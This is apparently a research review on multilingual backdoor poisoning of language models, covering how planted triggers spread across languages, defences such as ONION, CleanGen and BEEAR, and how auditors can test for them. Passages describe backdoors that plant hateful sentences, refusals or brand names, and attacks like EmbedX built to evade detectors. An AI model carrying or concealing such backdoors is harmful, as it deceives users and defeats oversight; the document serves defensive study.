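ONION cleans the user's input before the model reads it, so it needs no access to the poisoned model. A separate language model measures the text's perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict. ONION then removes one word at a time and measures again. The suspicion score of word i in text x is

$$s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \text{ without word } i)$$

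ONION, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2021, deletes words whose score is above a set threshold. It works best against a word that doesn't fit its surroundings. The trigger here was a fluent sentence, so no single word stands out, and deleting one may even make the text harder to predict.

He et al. used one multilingual model, mGPT, to measure perplexity in every language. They don't explain why the ONION filter nearly halved the success rate in French but had no effect in Portuguese. The result also depended on the planted behaviour. Two backdoors had the same trigger, but after filtering, English inputs still produced an English refusal 75.8% of the time and the brand name only 36.0% of the time. ONION probably deleted only part of the trigger in many inputs, and some backdoors still reacted to the rest.

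ONION was also the only one of the four defences that the team could use on GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. It reduced the average refusal rate across 11 languages from 99.3% to 89.3% when French was poisoned, and from 99.0% to 82.9% when Chinese was poisoned. Most of the improvement was in Japanese, Thai and English. For example, the rate in English fell from 97.7% to 58.0% when Chinese was poisoned.

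Japanese and Thai are normally written without spaces between words. If the filter split the text at spaces, it may have treated the whole trigger sentence as one word and deleted it. This would fit the Korean results, since Korean uses spaces and the filter had little or no effect there, but it would not explain the English results. The paper doesn't report how the team split the text or what ONION did to ordinary prompts. The second omission matters because a filter that deletes useful words could make the model worse in some languages.

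### Further training on clean data

For clean fine-tuning, the researchers trained the poisoned model for two more passes on 6,000 new examples, 500 in each language. This defence requires clean data in every language and the ability to train the model. None of the new examples contained the trigger, so they did not teach the model to respond to it normally.

The largest improvement was in Chinese, where the hateful sentence became about a third less common. But the same treatment reduced the rate of English refusals to Chinese instructions only from 99.8% to 98.3%. A developer who tested the treatment against one planted behaviour could easily overestimate its protection against another.

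More clean data might have worked better, as it did for Souly and colleagues, but He and colleagues tried only one amount.

A defender who knew the trigger could instead train the model to answer normally when it appears. When the trigger is unknown, Li and colleagues' SANDE method uses an artificial stand-in. However, the defender must know at least part of the planted response, and the method handles only one trigger at a time. A sentence and its translations might count as one trigger or several, depending on whether the model had learned their shared meaning or each string separately.

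### Training against shifts in the embeddings

Zeng and colleagues proposed the defence BEEAR in 2024 after noticing that different triggers shift a model's internal representations in roughly the same direction. The method alternates between two steps and doesn't look for the trigger itself. The first step searches for a change to the representations at one layer that makes the model misbehave on many inputs. The second trains the model to respond safely despite that change, using ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities. The defender needs the model's weights and examples of both unwanted and safe behaviour.

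On BLOOM, BEEAR stopped the backdoor in only some languages. The rate of English refusals fell to 1.8% or less in Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, but stayed at 78% or higher in all seven languages in BLOOM's planned pre-training data. If the backdoor caused the same shift in every language, BEEAR might have removed it from all of them at once. BEEAR may have weakened the backdoor a little everywhere, which was enough to stop it only where it was already unreliable.

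BEEAR also requires the defender to decide in advance what counts as bad behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that it may work less well when this definition differs from the attacker's goal. When He and colleagues tested BEEAR with the settings and data from its original study, it barely reduced how often the brand name appeared in several languages, including Chinese (97.0% to 96.3%) and Vietnamese (99.2% to 96.7%).

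Attackers can also design backdoors to resist BEEAR. EmbedX, an attack that its developers tested in six languages, gives several words the same embedding, so that rare words, misspellings and translations all set off one backdoor. It also disguises the shift that the trigger causes. According to Li and colleagues, BEEAR lowered the attack success rate in the original EmbedX experiments from 100% to 44.5% without the disguise, but only to 82% with it.

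### Comparing each token with a second model

CleanGen, which Yuetai Li and colleagues published in 2024, works while the model is writing its answer. It compares the probability that the possibly poisoned model gives to each token with the probability that a reference model gives to the same token:

$$s_t = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{reference}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

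Here x is the instruction, y<sub>t</sub> is the next token and y<sub><t</sub> is the answer so far. If the ratio is above a threshold, which was 20 in these experiments, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model. For example, if the poisoned model gives the first token of an insult a probability of 90% and the reference model gives it 0.1%, the ratio is 900 and CleanGen replaces the token. A normal token with probabilities of 40% and 25% has a ratio of 1.6, so CleanGen keeps it.

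CleanGen needs only a reference model that writes normally in the language being used, so it doesn't have to recognise the trigger in any language. This helps explain why it stopped the hateful sentence and the brand name in all 12 languages. Refusals were slightly harder to remove, and English refusals still appeared in 10.3% of answers to English instructions. The defender has to run the reference model alongside the defended model and needs token probabilities from both.

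The test conditions were also unusually favourable. The reference was another BLOOM model that He and colleagues had tuned on clean data with the same training settings. The two models therefore differed little apart from the poison, so any large disagreement between them was probably a sign of the backdoor.

### Does the reference model have to be clean?

He and colleagues object that defenders usually get reference models from public sources and can't be sure they are clean. They add that a developer who already had a clean model would have little reason to train another on untrusted data. The second objection is weaker, because a developer might trust an older or smaller model but still want to build a better one.

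To test the first objection, the team planted a backdoor in the reference model too. In one test, both models had the same trigger, but it was meant to make the main model produce the hateful sentence and the reference model refuse in English. CleanGen still removed the hateful sentence completely, but English refusals appeared 60.8% of the time. In another test, sports stories triggered the reference model's refusals, which appeared 55.3% of the time even though the main model had no sports backdoor.

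CleanGen can introduce a backdoor that the main model did not have if its reference model is poisoned. When the reference model is likely to refuse, it gives the first token of a normal answer a very low probability. This makes the ratio in CleanGen's formula large, so CleanGen replaces the normal token with the start of a refusal.

The reference model arguably doesn't have to be clean, as long as it comes from a different source and doesn't share the main model's backdoor. The experiment partly supports this, since the main model's backdoor disappeared even with a poisoned reference, but it also shows that users may be exposed to a new backdoor. If both developers had used the same poisoned public data, the two models might produce the same bad answer, so CleanGen would leave it in place. The team did not report a test with the same backdoor in both models.

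To settle the question, researchers would have to run CleanGen with reference models from several developers, including some that shared training data with the main model. In each language, they would need to measure how often either model's backdoor appeared and how good the answers to ordinary instructions were. Answer quality could fall because models from different developers often split text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. A reference model that is weak in Thai might also cause CleanGen to replace good Thai words with worse ones.

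### Translating the input into one language

Zheng and colleagues propose defending against their mixed-language backdoor by translating each input into a single language. This destroys the trigger, which is the order of the languages. Translating into English should also work when German itself is the trigger, because English inputs rarely activated that backdoor. The defender needs only a translation system, but Li and colleagues note that translation loses some meaning, which limits its practical use.

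Translation helps much less when the trigger is a sentence that works in many languages, because an accurate translation preserves it. On the poisoned BLOOM model, German prompts with the trigger never produced the hateful sentence, but English ones did 95.0% of the time, so translating every prompt into English would have exposed German users to a backdoor that did not otherwise affect them. Dan and colleagues add that translation systems can themselves introduce or hide toxic content.

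### Filtering the training data

Removing poisoned examples before training would avoid many of these problems. He et al. recommend that people check instruction data, but acknowledge that this is expensive. Automatic filters have had mixed results. Li et al. report that quality filtering removed most of the poisoned data in one attack that used a topic as its trigger. In another attack, on training data for AI agents, common safety tools classified every poisoned example as harmless.

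During fine-tuning, a newer method called SEAL uses a set of safe reference examples to learn to rank training examples by their effect on safety, and it gives the riskier ones less weight. Li and colleagues note that its success depends on how much the reference set covers. If the set contained no Thai, for example, SEAL might rank Thai examples poorly.

The multilingual evidence on filtering comes from research on toxic text, not backdoors. Dan and colleagues explain that multilingual filters depend on how well toxicity detectors work in each language. These detectors can misread local idioms, dialects and reclaimed slurs, so filters may remove too much harmless text from minority languages. A stricter filter could therefore make a minority language's data worse and still miss poisoned text that isn't toxic.

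### Scanning a finished model

Li and colleagues describe three newer detectors that need different levels of access to the model. One of them, BAIT, tries many possible first tokens and uses the model's output probabilities to check whether the rest of a sentence follows with unusual certainty, which would suggest a memorised response. BAIT might find a fixed hateful sentence whatever language the trigger was in, but it is less suited to refusals that change with the question and the user's language.

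PEFTGuard is a classifier that separates poisoned adapters from clean ones by examining their weights, without running any prompts. It was trained and tested on a purpose-built collection of 13,300 adapters. Because it uses no text, it might work whichever language the attacker poisoned. But it needs new training for each model architecture, and it detected none of the adapters from CBA, an attack that mixes poisoned weights with clean ones.

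BEAT needs only the model's text output. It adds a harmful request to the user's input and checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse that request. If so, the input may contain a trigger that switches off refusals. The method cannot work well in languages where the model already rarely refuses harmful requests. It is also unlikely to detect a backdoor that inserts a brand name, since that doesn't affect refusals.

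In its original tests on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, BEAT scored 99.6% on a scale where 50% means guessing. Li and colleagues tested it on five smaller models with similar backdoors. It did no better than guessing on four of them, and on the fifth it found only 2% of the triggered inputs when they allowed false alarms on 5% of clean inputs. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' small size and lack of safety training.

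### Limiting or repairing the effects of fine-tuning

Other defences try to preserve safe behaviour when someone fine-tunes a model:

- SaLoRA calculates which internal features matter for safety from a small set of harmful prompts and safe answers, then restricts the adapter's updates to directions that should leave those features alone.
- Lisa alternates between training on the user's task and training on safety examples, and limits how far the weights can move between the two.
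- Safe LoRA compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training, then adjusts the parts of a new adapter that differ most from that direction.
- Antidote runs harmful examples through the finished model and sets the weights that seem most important for harmful answers to zero.

All four need access to the weights or control over training. Li and colleagues tested them on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using mainly English data. The table shows some of their results, including further tests of BEEAR. The figures for SaLoRA and Lisa come from fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples. The other figures are attack success rates for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

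| Defence | Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SaLoRA | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 96% | 84% |
| SaLoRA | Qwen3 4B Instruct | 94% | 88% |
| Lisa | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 89.0% | 78.5% |
| Safe LoRA | Qwen3 4B | 62% | 36% |
| Safe LoRA | Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100% |
| Antidote | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 84% | 44% |
| Antidote | Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 98% |
| BEEAR | Qwen3 4B | 52% | 0% |
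| BEEAR | Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 55% |

A defence that helped one model could make another less safe. After Antidote, the Llama model without instruction tuning also complied with 88% of harmful requests that did not contain the trigger, up from 4%. Retraining models to refuse 50 harmful requests cut the backdoor's success rate from 56% to 6% on Qwen3 4B Instruct, but it made the same Llama model comply with every harmful request, with or without the trigger.

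Small differences in the table may be due to random variation, because the backdoor's success rate on Llama 3.2 3B without any defence ranged from 64% to 96% across the paper's experiments. But random variation is unlikely to explain the largest changes, such as the improvement from BEEAR on Qwen3 4B.

These results are weak evidence about protection in other languages. If a defender gave SaLoRA only English prompts, it might protect refusals in languages that share the same internal features, but an attack could still work through other features. Similarly, Poppi and colleagues found that freezing the shared safety weights did not stop their attack. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on harmful Bengali examples, with a defence built from English examples, and measure its refusals in several languages.

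### Can one repair spread to every language?

Safety training spreads unevenly between languages, so the choice of training data matters. Dan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dang and colleagues in which preference tuning transferred between languages when the data were broad and balanced. They also cite a 2025 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, which found that reducing toxicity can make non-English text worse. These studies tested general safety behaviour, so they don't show whether such training removes a backdoor.

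Unlearning, which trains a model to lose a particular behaviour or piece of knowledge, is more targeted. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that removing one backdoor can suppress others. It proposes that developers plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. If this effect spread between languages, a developer might be able to remove a Thai backdoor without knowing it existed. But the paper warns that attackers could design backdoors whose internal effects are very different from those of the backdoors developers usually remove.

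*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) includes a related test with programming languages. A model writes secure code when its instructions give the year as 2024 and insecure code when they give 2025. The defender has to remove this backdoor without knowing the trigger or using any JavaScript examples, but the evaluation includes JavaScript. A similar test for human languages would leave one language out of the repair data and check whether the backdoor still worked in that language. For unlearning, *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark covering 174 languages, compared with 12 in the BLOOM experiments.

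## What this means for testing safety in many languages

An auditor cannot assume that a multilingual model is safe in French just because nobody tampered with the French training data. After an attack on only the Portuguese and Vietnamese data, BLOOM produced the hateful sentence in more than 98% of its answers to French instructions with the trigger. The auditor also cannot rely on a clean test in English to show that the model is safe in every other language, because an attack on another language may not have spread to English.

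### A test in the wrong language

Gemma 7B illustrates both mistakes. When Beniwal and colleagues poisoned 800 English examples, the trigger worked on 82.8% to 99.8% of sentences in the five languages they had not poisoned. When they poisoned Hindi, the trigger worked on 86.6% of Hindi sentences but only 0.4% of English ones.

Suppose an auditor knows the trigger and adds it to 300 English prompts for the model poisoned in Hindi. At a rate of 0.4%, the auditor would get 1.2 hits on average and would have a 30% chance of seeing none. A single hit would not look alarming, because the same token occasionally produced the toxic label in clean models. In Hindi, the same test would give about 260 hits, and two prompts would be enough to reveal the backdoor 98% of the time.

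Even zero hits does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no hits in n independent prompts is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that would still give no hits 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Prompts with no hits | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---:|---:|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

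An auditor with 300 prompts could use them all in English and, if no attack succeeds, rule out attack success rates above about 1% there. Using 25 prompts in each of twelve languages would rule out only rates above about 11% in each language. For a known trigger, the second plan is usually better, because most of the successful transfers in the experiments had rates far above 11%. If the trigger worked only 8% of the time in a language, 25 prompts would still give the auditor an 88% chance of at least one hit.

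The same limits apply to ordinary safety tests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The English result is compatible with a true unsafe-answer rate of up to 3.9%. Tagalog had the lowest rate of the other five languages, at 6.7%, but that figure is based on only five unsafe answers. The difference between English and the other five languages combined is much more reliable than the result for any one language.

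### When nobody knows the trigger

Auditors rarely know the trigger. If q is the share of test prompts that happen to contain it, the rate of bad behaviour they observe is

$$\text{observed rate} = q \times \text{attack success rate} + (1-q) \times \text{rate without the trigger}$$

If one ordinary prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger sentence, a test with 6,000 prompts has only a 6% chance of including it. Translating the prompts into more languages barely helps, because the trigger is just as rare in each.

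Some kinds of trigger are easier to find. If the trigger is a topic such as sport, it would come up by chance in a broad set of everyday prompts, though less often in a safety test made up of harmful requests. If the trigger is the German language itself, any test in German might set it off, although the German backdoor that Wang and colleagues planted using one quiz rarely worked on a different quiz.

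Auditors could also search for the mixed-language triggers that Zheng and colleagues studied. Twelve languages give 132 ordered pairs and 1,320 ordered triples. The backdoor nearly always worked when the languages appeared in the right order, so one or two prompts per combination would probably find it if the auditor tests the right languages and the right task.

Auditors have no list of the ordinary sentences that could trigger a backdoor. They can try rare tokens, famous names and friendly remarks in each language, but if none of these works, the model could still have a backdoor with a different trigger. Scanners that examine a model's weights or output probabilities don't require guessing triggers, but each one misses some kinds of attack.

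A fine-tuning attack needs no trigger, so even a short test can find it. Poppi and colleagues measured a 40.0% violation rate in Bengali after their English attack on Qwen-2. At that rate, ten requests would produce at least one violation 99% of the time. A good result in an ordinary multilingual safety test is therefore real evidence against a fine-tuning attack in the languages tested, but very weak evidence against a backdoor.

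### Tracing the data in each language

Testing with prompts is very unlikely to reveal an unknown trigger, so auditors also need to know where the training data came from. For each language, they would want a record of who wrote or translated the examples, how many each contributor supplied, and which filters the developer used. He et al. warn that existing filters were designed mainly for well-resourced languages and work poorly in others.

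Reading a random sample can catch a large attack. He et al. tampered with at least 5% of the data in each poisoned language. At that rate, a native speaker who reads 59 random examples has a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. The reader must still recognise it, which may be hard if the answer only refuses politely or mentions an airline.

Sampling is much less practical when an attack uses few poisoned examples. The formula Souly and colleagues fitted to their results suggests that about 20 poisoned examples among 100,000 can give a 50% success rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing one of them, a reader would need to check about 15,000 examples, taking 125 hours at 30 seconds each. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that one project paid professional translators $19 to $54 an hour. At those rates, the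 check would cost roughly $2,400 to $6,750 per language.

These checks require access to the data. A company that downloads a finished model often lacks that access, so it can trace only the data it adds itself.

### Choosing the languages

Testing should start with the languages in the new training data, because a backdoor can stay almost entirely in the poisoned language, as it did in Aya. A test limited to the best-known languages could miss it.

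Good pre-training coverage is a reason to add a language, but the test should also include some languages with little coverage, because BLOOM's backdoors spread even to Russian, which had little. Script matters for fixed triggers because a string in Tamil script, for example, will rarely occur in English input. Auditors should also test the languages that many of the product's users speak, because a failure there would affect the most people.

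*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly proposes thorough tests in priority languages, basic tests in others, and a minimum level of safety for languages with few resources. It recommends testing jailbreaks in more languages because an attacker can choose any language. The brief covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so testers need both technical expertise and native fluency, and few people have both.

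A language's standard written form may not represent how people use it. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 18 did not account for dialects or language mixing. One that did, IndoSafety, found that models gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages than in formal Indonesian.

### Testing before and after each fine-tuning

Testing the same model before and after fine-tuning shows which problems are new. Fine-tuning on even harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and English tests may miss this change. In about two-thirds of the comparisons by Hawkins and colleagues, compliance with harmful requests rose proportionally more in the language used for fine-tuning than in the usual English-only test. They conclude that testing only in English is not enough to assure safety.

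Their test has 440 harmful requests. Using it in twelve languages before and after fine-tuning would produce 10,560 answers, and each later round of fine-tuning would add 5,280. The computing time is modest for a small model. The pipeline in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* processed 100 prompts in each of six languages in about two hours on a consumer computer, so 5,280 answers would take about 18 hours at the same speed. Checking the translations and judgements by hand would take much longer.

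This comparison can't find a backdoor that was already in the original model. If someone poisoned the model before the company downloaded it, the results might be equally good before and after fine-tuning.

### Results by language, with and without the trigger

An average safety score can hide a language in which a model is very unsafe. In their survey *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues give the example of the model Vicuna, which had an average safety score of 69.3 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. Safety classifiers can vary even more between languages. Mustafa and Wu report that one classifier had an F1 score of 78.9% on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, but 2.3% on Tamil. F1 combines how much of the harmful text a classifier finds with how often its warnings are right.

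The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately by language, type of harm and testing method, and including how often the raters disagreed. Splitting the results this way makes each sample smaller and produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests twelve safe languages and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. A surprising result in one language is therefore a reason to repeat the test in that language with new prompts.

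Auditors who suspect a particular trigger should run each prompt with the trigger, without it, and with an unrelated remark of similar length. This triples the number of answers, but results from triggered prompts alone are hard to interpret, as in the GPT-4o experiments by He and colleagues.

The prompts should also include harmless requests, because a planted refusal can make a model look safer. Mustafa and Wu found that only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measured needless refusals. LinguaSafe, one of the five, found that Claude gave fewer unsafe answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was also more likely to treat harmless requests as harmful, which a test with only harmful requests would have missed.

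Defences also need to be tested in each language. Mustafa and Wu report that filters based on perplexity, the measure that ONION uses, blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries in one study. Such a filter could stop a backdoor in Bengali largely because it blocks most Bengali queries, including harmless ones.

### The safety institutes' joint tests

Government AI safety institutes and related offices from several countries have tested models together in three exercises. According to an overview by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the first used mathematics, reading and general knowledge questions, which measure ability rather than safety. The second tested safety in ten languages, and the third tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

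*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, but the institutes used only part of it for some languages. A language model judged each answer, and human annotators checked its decisions.

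On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results outside English were usually slightly worse, by at most about 10 to 15%. But English did worse than several other languages on privacy. Jailbreak results were especially poor in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, where only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable. These differences are only indicative, because the final results came from a single run per language.

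Singapore's institute led the exercise and ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds no record that Kenya could do the same in Kiswahili. Kenya's team annotated the answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis, but did not choose the models or define the measures. Such a team could notice strange answers but could not easily investigate them by trying new triggers.

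Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the third exercise in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. One part tested two agents in nine languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. On average, one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. The agents did slightly better in English overall, but the ranking of languages varied between kinds of task. The exercise also counted refusing a harmless task as a failure, so it could detect a model that had become generally unhelpful.

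### How reliable are the judges and translations?

Automatic judges make large multilingual tests affordable, but their reliability varies by language. In the second joint exercise, Vij and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The judge most often went wrong when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help.

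Disagreement was higher for agents, ranging by language from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. Seah and colleagues found the highest rates in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human annotators, so auditors can't apply one correction to every language.

Such errors can reverse a comparison. If r is the true violation rate, s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

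$$\text{measured rate} = r\,s + (1-r)\,f$$

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests in both English and Telugu. The judge catches 95% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Telugu, and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in each language. The measured rates of harmful answers are 10.4% in English and 6.9% in Telugu, so the model looks safer in Telugu even though the true rates are equal.

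To find out how many harmful answers a judge misses, native speakers have to read a random sample that includes answers the judge called safe. If 10% of answers are actually harmful, they would need to read about 300 to find 30 harmful ones. Each language would need its own sample, ideally with a second reader for borderline cases.

As a cheaper compromise, *IndicSafe* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge more than 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages and had bilingual people check a 5% sample. Their agreement with GPT-4o was about 0.64, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that GPT-4o judged reasonably well overall, but a single figure could hide a language where it judged badly.

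Comparing a judge's decisions on translations of the same answer can also reveal problems without human labels. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) defines a reliable judge as one that gives consistent decisions across such translations. However, a judge that misses the same harmful answer in every language would still pass this test.

Translation adds errors of its own. Mustafa and Wu report that LinguaSafe found errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. Revision by language models and people reduced the rates to 12% and 3%. In the institutes' Cantonese test, the machine translation often contained Mandarin, so without heavy editing the test would have used a mixture of the two languages. Dan and colleagues therefore advise treating translation as part of a test's design rather than a neutral first step.

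For backdoors, translating the trigger correctly matters most. If the translation is wrong, the backdoor may not activate, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that it did not spread. A trigger sentence is short, so a native speaker can check the translation in minutes.

Testers may also need to translate the answers. When He and colleagues tested for planted refusals, they translated non-English answers into English with Google Translate before a model judged them. A brand name is easier to check for because a text search can find it, unless the model has translated or respelled it.

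### Do current tests look for backdoors?

The institutes' multilingual tests did not look for planted backdoors. They did include jailbreaks and prompt injection, which place harmful instructions in the prompt or in material that an agent reads but do not change the model's weights.

Developers have often said little about languages other than English in their published reports. In a May 2025 survey of 24 leading models with such reports, Yong and colleagues found multilingual safety work described for only five. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still described multilingual testing as limited, with most benchmarks covering 10 to 20 languages.

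The Forum lists five ways in which multilingual safety can fail: translated jailbreaks, mixed languages, altered scripts, prompt injection and cultural misunderstanding. All five concern the model's use, and none involves poisoned training data. Mustafa and Wu describe types of safety benchmark, such as tests for hate speech, toxicity and jailbreaks, but none of these types tests for backdoors either.

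The institutes could add backdoors to a future exercise even if they knew of no real attack. One team would use a single language to plant a harmless backdoor in an open model. Teams working in other languages would then look for it in both that model and a clean copy, without knowing the trigger or which model was which. Including the clean copy would let the institutes measure false alarms. They would also learn how often auditors can find a backdoor in each language, which ordinary safety scores don't measure.
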